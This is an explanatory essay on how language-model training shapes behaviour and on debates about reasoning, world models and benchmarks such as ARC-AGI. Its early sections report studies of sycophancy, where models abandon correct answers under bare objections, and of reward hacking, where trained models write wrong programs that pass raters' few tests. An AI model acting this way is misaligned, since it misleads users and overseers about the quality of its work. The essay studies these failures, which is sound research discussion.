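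The second behavior is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the behavior in Tülu 3, but in Olmo 2 it became more common at every stage.

Measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on the test, even for the same model. Yang and colleagues studied Tülu 3, which was built from the base model Llama 3.1. They used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and found that the share of correct answers abandoned fell from 59% to 45% after preference training. Yao and colleagues found that the same base model rarely gave way to a bare objection, and that models trained from it gave way more. Training can evidently make a model more resistant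 to arguments but less resistant to mere displeasure.

### Whether preference training adds abilities

The formula above gives some support to Sutskever's view that the later stage specifies behavior and doesn't teach new knowledge, because it only multiplies the probabilities of answers that the starting model could already give. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, so this limit is weaker than it appears. With *β* at 0.5, a reward advantage of about 7 would raise an answer from one in a million to an even chance. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while real training changes parameters that affect the answers to every prompt.

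Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They measured the gap in log-probability between each model's top two answers before any user made a claim. Training after the base stage made this gap about two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, so the base models already had most of the knowledge that those three sets test.

The larger lead also makes a model look less sycophantic than it is. Suppose a base model gives the right answer three times the probability of a wrong one. If a user's suggestion multiplies the wrong answer's odds against the right one by five, the model switches to the wrong answer. If later training raises the lead to 50 to 1, the same suggestion still leaves the right answer ten times as probable. The model no longer switches, even though the suggestion shifts the odds by the same factor.

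On the fourth set, TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, accuracy changed by up to 17 points. Even a gain of this size may not reflect new knowledge, because later training may only make the model give an answer it could already have given, as with the Sahara.

Some evidence points the other way. The base models rarely gave way to an objection made without an argument, so training after pretraining can produce behavior that is rare in base models. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, although those tests were not used in training. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. The model had become better at satisfying a new judge, which is a kind of skill, though not the one the task was meant to teach.

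One way to test whether later training created an ability is to let the base model try each problem thousands of times. If it occasionally succeeds by a sound method rather than by guessing, later training has made an existing ability reliable. But this distinction depends partly on what we count as an ability. We would not usually say that someone can solve a type of problem if they succeed once in a thousand attempts, and improving to nine in ten would look like learning.

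The evidence so far favors the view that preference training mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. This evidence isn't strong, because the models were small and had to choose a letter without a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues' accuracy results also combine the effects of all later training, so they don't isolate the effect of ratings. If the view is right, the approval version of the argument is not enough by itself, because raters can select for an ability only if the model already shows it some of the time.

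### Replacing the rater with a check

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with an answer key or a set of tests. If the check catches every error, model A in the invented example gains nothing by hiding its mistakes and can score higher only by making fewer. Wen and colleagues found roughly this when they rewarded a model for true correctness. Its accuracy improved, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often.

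In the same study's programming experiment, a computer set the reward by running only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this reward to imitate their raters, who tended to write a few simple tests. It led to the largest rise in approval of the three experiments, with almost no gain in accuracy. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program written before training.

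Shapira and colleagues treat a biased check as a specification error, because a correct check would separate good results from bad ones. Developers can often fix such a check by adding tests. But if a reward model learned its bias from human raters, training it to predict their choices more accurately will preserve the bias.

Even a perfect check of a model's answers leaves its other behaviour unchecked. An answer key for a physics problem can't distinguish a sound derivation from one with two errors that cancel out. It also doesn't check how the model talks to people about politics. Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 82% to 93.5%, during training on checked outcomes. They traced sycophancy by scoring the text that models train on, but this stage supplies only prompts and rewards, so the cause is unknown. In Tülu 3, agreement rose by only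 1.5 points during the same stage.

Reinforcement learning resembles repeated prediction on data that keep improving, because a critic, such as a rater or a test, picks out the model's better answers. This can take a model beyond the human text it started from. But if the critic can't tell a good answer from a better one, it scores them the same, and training doesn't favor the better one. Progress should therefore stop when the critic can no longer tell which answers are better. That point may be far above human performance for a problem with an exact check, but much lower for career advice, where nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

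An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the critic matters. They told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers to each, and had a critic pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 picked an agreeing answer about 75% of the time. An ideal critic that always ranked truthful answers higher still picked one about 25% of the time. So in about half the cases, the model had produced a truthful answer but the Claude 2 reward model picked an agreeing one. In the remaining quarter, presumably none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so no critic could have picked one that was.

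Training on human judgement is limited by what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and someone who couldn't write a boiler repair manual can tell whether the boiler works. Training on approval can therefore make a model better than its raters at any task where success is easier to recognise than to achieve.

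Abilities learned on tasks with a check may also carry over to tasks without one. A model that has learned in algebra to test each step and go back after a mistake might do the same with a legal argument. In that case, the critic would limit which tasks developers can train on, but not where the model can use what it has learned. The reward doesn't guarantee this, though, because a model could earn full marks with methods that work only when the answer is a number or a program that runs.

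## What the objective leaves open about how a model works

A perfect score on a multiplication test shows that a system can multiply, but not how. The method matters when conditions change. Long multiplication and a table of quarter squares give the same products, but only long multiplication still works when a number falls outside the table, though it may take more steps.

The training objective scores only a model's output, so we can't infer from it how the model produces that output. Both sides of the dispute often make this inference anyway. Critics argue that a system built to predict tokens can't contain anything like thought, and proponents argue that a good enough predictor must contain something very like it.

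### The "just a predictor" objection

Critics often say that a language model can't reason because it is just predicting the next token. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system can contain only what its training objective names.
3. The objective names tokens and probabilities, but not reasoning or understanding.
4. So a language model contains no reasoning or understanding.

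People who make the argument usually leave premise 2 unstated, and it is false. The objective doesn't specify grammar either, yet researchers can find grammatical structure in a model's internal states, as van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models*. In "the capital city of the Netherlands", for example, a model can represent "of the Netherlands" as a phrase that modifies "the capital city", which helps it predict "Amsterdam". The paper claims only that training on prediction produces structure that the objective doesn't specify, not that this amounts to real understanding.

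Premise 1 is also false of current assistants, which are further trained on preferences and checked outcomes. But a critic can reply that this training is an addition to a machine that still basically predicts tokens, so the objection depends on premise 2 either way.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more cautious. In his view, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. He calls it an engineering fact that language models predict tokens. But he also writes that prediction is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems", as Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote him in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. He therefore accepts that models can solve such problems, and objects mainly to describing this ability in words we use for human minds.

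His engineering fact is about what a model outputs, and it leaves open how the model produces it. Two weather forecasters may both issue only probabilities of rain, even though one simulates the atmosphere on a computer and the other goes by an aching knee.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies to the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that it confuses several levels of description, which exist in people too:

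| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the way it learns | Evolution, which favors survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How it learns | The brain predicts what the senses will register next | Training improves predictions of the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of tigers, methods for doing sums | Probably a world model and methods of its own |
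| How the parts carry this out | Activity in nerve cells | Activity in an artificial network |

Alexander thinks people are predictors in the same sense that models are. A child learns to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But someone doing a sum isn't thinking about what a teacher will say, let alone about reproduction, even though evolution shaped their brain. Similarly, prediction can shape a model without being a good description of the steps the model takes on a maths problem.

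The comparison with evolution refutes premise 2, since one counterexample is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that models think. Selection for reproductive success produced oak trees and tapeworms as well as people, and very few species can do arithmetic. Alexander calls the comparison slightly off because token prediction is more like the brain's prediction of its own sensory input. That version of the comparison relies on predictive coding, an influential but unsettled theory of how the brain learns.

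People at work are also further from their original objective than models are. A celibate monk uses his brain for something evolution never selected for. A chatbot still does what pretraining rewarded, assigning probabilities to tokens, so we might expect pretraining to leave clearer traces in its everyday behavior.

Grzankowski and colleagues object to calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor. A model's hardware only does arithmetic, so a critic could equally call the model just a number cruncher. Nobody stops at that description, because developers adjusted the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Developers then adjust the model further to answer questions and give advice, so "next-token predictor" is incomplete for the same reason. Similarly, Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colors and molds. By contrast, many people use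 WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues consider it just a water displacer, because its makers don't seem to have redesigned it for the new use.

This argument applies to assistants but not base models, and it concerns what a model is for. A horoscope column is for giving advice, but we can't infer from this how its writer arrives at the advice.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they know. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model knows the great pitchers of the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to mention what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the objection that models just predict the next token to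 the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of selection and so misses how whole genomes and organisms work. Their argument about explanation holds whether or not models reason, because it requires only that two next-token predictors can differ internally.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Two predictors can differ inside, which is also a problem for the training-objective argument. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could pass a Turing test by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the one so far and gives the next line. Block concluded that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

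If Block's table also listed how often people say each thing, the machine would reach the lowest possible loss on hour-long conversations. It would also count as having "something equivalent" to a human ability, because the table, unlike a short list of stored answers, has an entry for every new case that can come up within the hour. A system that predicts perfectly could therefore be either reasoning or looking things up.

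Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. If only two continuations made sense at each of 300 points in a conversation, there would be 2³⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real model has to use the same parameters in a vast number of conversations, so it must have learned some regularities in them.

Some lookup tables are small enough for a model to store. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a large model could easily store all the answers. It might then handle longer numbers with rules of thumb, such as getting the last digit right and estimating the rest. Such a model would answer every question correctly on a test with two-digit numbers.

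Researchers have found mechanisms that resemble this mixture. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite two studies of models' internal computations, one on a board game and one on arithmetic. Both found that the models used collections of rules of thumb, or "bags of heuristics", instead of a single coherent method.

### What prediction builds inside a model

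Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. This is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. To predict it, a model has to track how many characters the line already has and compare that with the usual width. If a line has 74 characters, the limit is 80 and the next word is "telescope", the line has to break before that word.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares two counts by rotating one curve against another. Using a separate dimension for each possible count would take about 100 dimensions, and with only one dimension the network couldn't tell neighboring counts apart. Training on prediction produced a way to count and compare, although neither is part of the training objective. But people don't count by rotating curves, so the study doesn't support the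 idea that a good predictor works as a human does.

The game of Othello is a simple setting in which researchers can check what a model represents. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color, so legality depends on the current position. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves.

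To test whether the model kept track of the position, they trained a probe, a separate small network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal state. The probe was highly accurate. But the model might not use information that a probe can read, so they also edited the internal state to match a different position. The predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model used the board to choose them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing a listener call out legal moves in your game, then finding seeds next to them laid out in a grid that matches it.

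A simpler kind of probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, had done badly at reading black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of weights picks out black on every turn. A simple probe works well if it looks for "mine" and "yours". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

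These experiments show that prediction can produce a world model. Vafa and colleagues tested whether models also rely on their world model when they learn something new. They trained five kinds of network on Othello, then trained each one further on small data sets that gave every position a random label. A network that relies on board positions should treat two lists of moves alike if both lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Pretraining raised the score for the other four designs, but none came close to 1.

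When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the board, it often put discs in the wrong places. Yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the model had recovered enough of the position to work out which moves were legal. The loss on one move doesn't penalise a mistake about a disc that makes no difference to that move, even though the disc may matter ten moves later. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because a model can use a partial board to choose moves without using it for other tasks.

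Vafa and other colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, in transformers trained on taxi routes through New York. The transformers nearly always chose a possible turn, but the street map implied by their routes was incoherent and included streets that don't exist. These mistakes matter little on ordinary routes but become apparent when a driver has to take a detour.

### Orbits without gravity

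The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the movements of planets. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve.

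The model learned from 10 million sequences of positions in simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that had found Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces and found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. In one group, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

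That comparison is somewhat unfair. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its path. A model that receives only positions therefore has little chance of working out the mass. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighboring intervals are as unrelated as those for "cat" and "Tuesday", and the model has to learn from the data which intervals are close. A model needs accurate distances to find a law that depends on distance, but this one had learned them only roughly, so a circular orbit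 looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. The physics a model learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Newton's law suits a short history because the last two positions are enough to calculate the planet's position and velocity.

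Both versions had to predict the next position, and whether they used Kepler's method or Newton's depended on a limit on their input. So the original result shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee that a model will learn physical laws, but it doesn't show that prediction can't lead to them.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether models infer facts that their training data imply. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered places, with actions that lead from one place to another. In one kind of world, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from place 1 to place 2, "right" must lead from 2 back to 1, even if that step is missing from the training data. They held back 5% of the steps for testing, all of which followed from the remaining steps and the rule.

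In ordinary training, the model was given each place on a two-step path before it predicted the next one. It learned every step in the training data but did no better than chance on unseen steps. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help.

Hiding the place in the middle of the path changed the result. The model now received a starting place and two actions, and had to work out where they led. Its accuracy on unseen steps rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule:

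- one action undoes another
- two actions lead to the same place in either order
- one action is equivalent to two others in a row

The model still failed to learn that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. As in the path-finding task, it had been shown the intermediate answer, so it only needed to look up one link at a time.

Detkov and Thomson also used next-token prediction to train language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on family facts about people with invented names. One version of the text had sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other had sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models were then asked for grandparents that the text never named as such. Models trained on the first version were right about 1% of the time, and models trained on the second were right 73% of the time. The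 objective and the families were the same, so the difference in accuracy came from the wording alone.

Hints in the text account for some of the 73%, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly gives the answer. When the researchers removed such hints in an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The language models did not learn from either phrasing to infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines has a child called Dana.

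Inferences that depended on other inferences were harder. After training on two-step paths with the middle hidden, a model got 95% of unseen steps right if they followed directly from the data, 49% if it had to infer another unseen step first, and 15% if it needed one more round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% figure to 95%. All of these models were small and had to answer immediately. The task is easier for a model that can write down "Dana's parent is Ines" before it answers.

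### Traces of the objective in a model's mistakes

The objective doesn't determine the mechanism, but it helps predict where a model will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues also draw on evolution, but make almost the opposite point to Alexander's. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and now that people walk on two, many get back pain. Next-token prediction (also called autoregression) might leave similar weaknesses in models that people now use for other things. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents this kind of reasoning as an example of computational-level analysis, which examines the problem a system has to solve rather than its inner workings.

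McCoy and colleagues expected models to make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has only one right answer. They tested this with rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. In one case, it turned "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

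They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

Suppose a model decodes letters a little unreliably, so that a scrambled word seems to fit "jungle", the right answer, four times as well as "bridge". If "bridge" is ten times as likely as "jungle" in that sentence, the model will favor "bridge" by 10 to 4. A model that decoded perfectly would find that the letters fit only "jungle" and would choose it however unusual the word was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

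GPT-4 showed the same tendency on other tasks:

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in rot-13, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

A task's frequency mattered as well as its difficulty. Shifting letters by two places takes fewer steps than shifting them by 13, but rot-13, the 13-place shift, is about 60 times as common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 did much better on rot-13. For this reason, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy chose shift ciphers to separate memorisation from reasoning in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32,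 the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

The results make it unlikely that GPT-4 had learned a general method for shifting letters and applied it reliably. They don't show that it couldn't do the tasks, because McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an immediate answer, and they say that asking for step-by-step work can raise accuracy substantially. People also misread unexpected words, so sensitivity to probability does not by itself distinguish models from humans.

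In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more tokens before giving an improbable answer. It was right 99.9% of the time when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, but it needed far more tokens than when using the first letters, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

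*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar results, although it was not designed to repeat the experiment. In one test with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts exactly right and 20% of random ones. In another example, when asked to shift "udnler" back by three letters, which gives "rakibo", it described the method correctly but answered "ranker", a real word. No one appears to have published a repeat of the full cipher study on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

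McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the effect could survive training on reasoning. A model still writes its chain of thought by predicting tokens, so it can produce a probable but wrong letter or word at any step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer looks most plausible. They propose having the model run a short program for such tasks, since a program that shifts letters works the same way whether or not the letters spell a word.

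## What tests of abstraction and reasoning show

Tests of abstraction and reasoning change the task itself so that a model can't just recall the answer, whereas the cipher tests change how probable the right answer is. Researchers test abstraction by showing a model a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and asking it to apply the rule to new material. They test reasoning with problems that take several steps, in a combination the model is unlikely to have memorised.

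### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The best-known tests of abstraction are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The first two versions use puzzles made of colored grids. In this invented example of the same form, dots stand for black, # for gray and letters for other colors.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

R . . #     R R R #     . . . .     . . . .     . . . . .
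. . . .  →  . . R .     B . # .  →  B B # .     G . . . #  →  ?
. . . .     . . R .     . . . .     . B . .     . . . . .
. . . .     . . R .     . . . .     . B . .     . . . . .
```

A solver who saw only the first example might conclude that the line always turns down in the third column. But in the second example it turns in the second column. Both examples fit a rule in which the line runs right until it meets the gray cell and then goes down to the edge. In the test, green therefore fills the first four cells of the second row and continues down the fourth column. A language model usually receives such grids as rows of numbers, and it has to get every cell right.

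ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition on the same kind of puzzle, held between those dates, and that the best team scored 24%. That score is not directly comparable with the other two because competition entries run under strict computing limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The main trend in 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises a program for each puzzle. A score achieved this way is due partly to the loop and partly to any model inside it.

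ARC-AGI-3, which followed on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. The models often noticed what one action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for one they knew. Sometimes a model finished a level without learning how the game worked, so it couldn't apply what it had done to the next level.

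GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same page reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness, the "provider adapter". A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. The table gives some of Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

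| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

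The adapter does not supply knowledge of the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply that general settings available to all customers are fair, while a harness built for the benchmark is not. Astra's 99.9% therefore shows what the model can do when it keeps its reasoning, but the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other developers' models.

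ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had played the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. It kept notes on each game in a private shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. This is good evidence of abstraction as defined above, since Astra found the rules by acting and then used them to plan.

Astra's performance on the test games is weaker evidence of a general ability. Because the games are hidden, a model can't rely on memorised solutions, but a developer could still train it on many similar games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

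FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has been one of the hardest tests of long chains of reasoning. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it to 43. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra, which corresponds to 42 of the 43. A program can check the answers, so the problems resemble tasks that developers can use to train models on verified outcomes. A high score shows that a model can reason through hard mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning ability in subjects without an answer key.

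### Familiar tasks with a twist

Skeptics have long suspected that models succeed by recalling procedures for common versions of a task. Wu and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by changing the assumptions behind familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 14 is 42, because 7 + 4 is one nine with two left over. The method is the one children learn for ordinary addition, but the base-10 answer, 41, is wrong.

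GPT-4 did much worse on the altered tasks than on the usual ones, though often better than chance. The researchers also asked it simple questions to check that it understood the changes. The results suggest that GPT-4 had learned something general but relied heavily on the usual versions, much as it did with the common and rare ciphers.

People also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish reciting from reasoning. But someone who understands carrying can get most such sums right by taking more time. Unlike later models, GPT-4 wasn't trained to produce long chains of thought, so we can't infer from this study how those models would do.

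Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested some of the later models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

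In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long list without error. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, that is more than 160,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models got zero for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one.

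His objections explain the scores of zero on the largest puzzles. Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error, if its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. But his objections don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is much more common in textbooks and on the web, so familiarity probably made a difference. The study is good evidence that these 2025 models reasoned unevenly and carried out long procedures unreliably, but not that their reasoning was an illusion.

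Newer tests measure whether models can apply a skill to problems that also require something else. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. When a problem needed a different strategy from the one they had practised, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

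Training on combined problems seems to supply much of what was missing. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for editing tasks. Training on only insertion or only deletion gave little or no improvement on tasks that mixed the two, while training on mixed tasks improved performance on both kinds.

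Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, and examined the structure of the solutions. After training, the models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions of new shapes. They learned expressions that split the work evenly before those with one long chain of nested steps, and some nested forms remained difficult. Models can therefore reuse parts of what they know in new arrangements, but how well they do so depends on the arrangement.

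### Human-level intelligence, or only good performance

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Johnson summarises it for the University of California, where all four work. The four argue that general intelligence means breadth across subjects and depth within them, and that we should not ask a machine for perfection, since no person is perfect or knows everything.

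They sort the evidence into three levels of difficulty. The lowest is adequate conversation, such as passing a Turing test. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They think leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that we accept less than that as proof of general intelligence in people.

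The first level provides little evidence about reasoning, because judges in the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed seldom tested it. The second provides stronger evidence, which the ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath results later in the year reinforced.

In one published reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and models are not comparable black boxes. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do by "statistical optimization of token prediction". He would accept a claim of general intelligence only if this known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behavior.

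This is a careful version of the "just a predictor" objection, and it has the same weakness, because we can't tell what a model computes just from how it was trained. Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet, since some mechanism produces every system's behavior, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the inference from test scores to general intelligence. Their essay is a longer version of another reply in *Nature*. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had not seen before, although nobody credits pigeons with flexible reasoning on that basis. They also cite a comparison in which models and people often gave news sources the same rating but used different criteria.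 When evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while models tended to answer confidently.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that equal scores don't imply equal methods, and that developers can train for a test. But Chen and colleagues don't require a system to use human methods, so the dispute is largely about what "general intelligence" should mean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use an older definition that stresses reliable performance in new environments and the pursuit of goals. They write that current systems have no lasting goals and depend on people to set their tasks and correct them. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this definition, because the player has to find the goal, and Astra did well on it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system stays reliable for months in a workplace where the rules change.

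### Language without thought

Another skeptical position concerns what word prediction can teach. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2024) distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language to do things in the world. Formal competence is enough to recognize that "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" is correct English, but inferring that the cabinet may be locked takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people.

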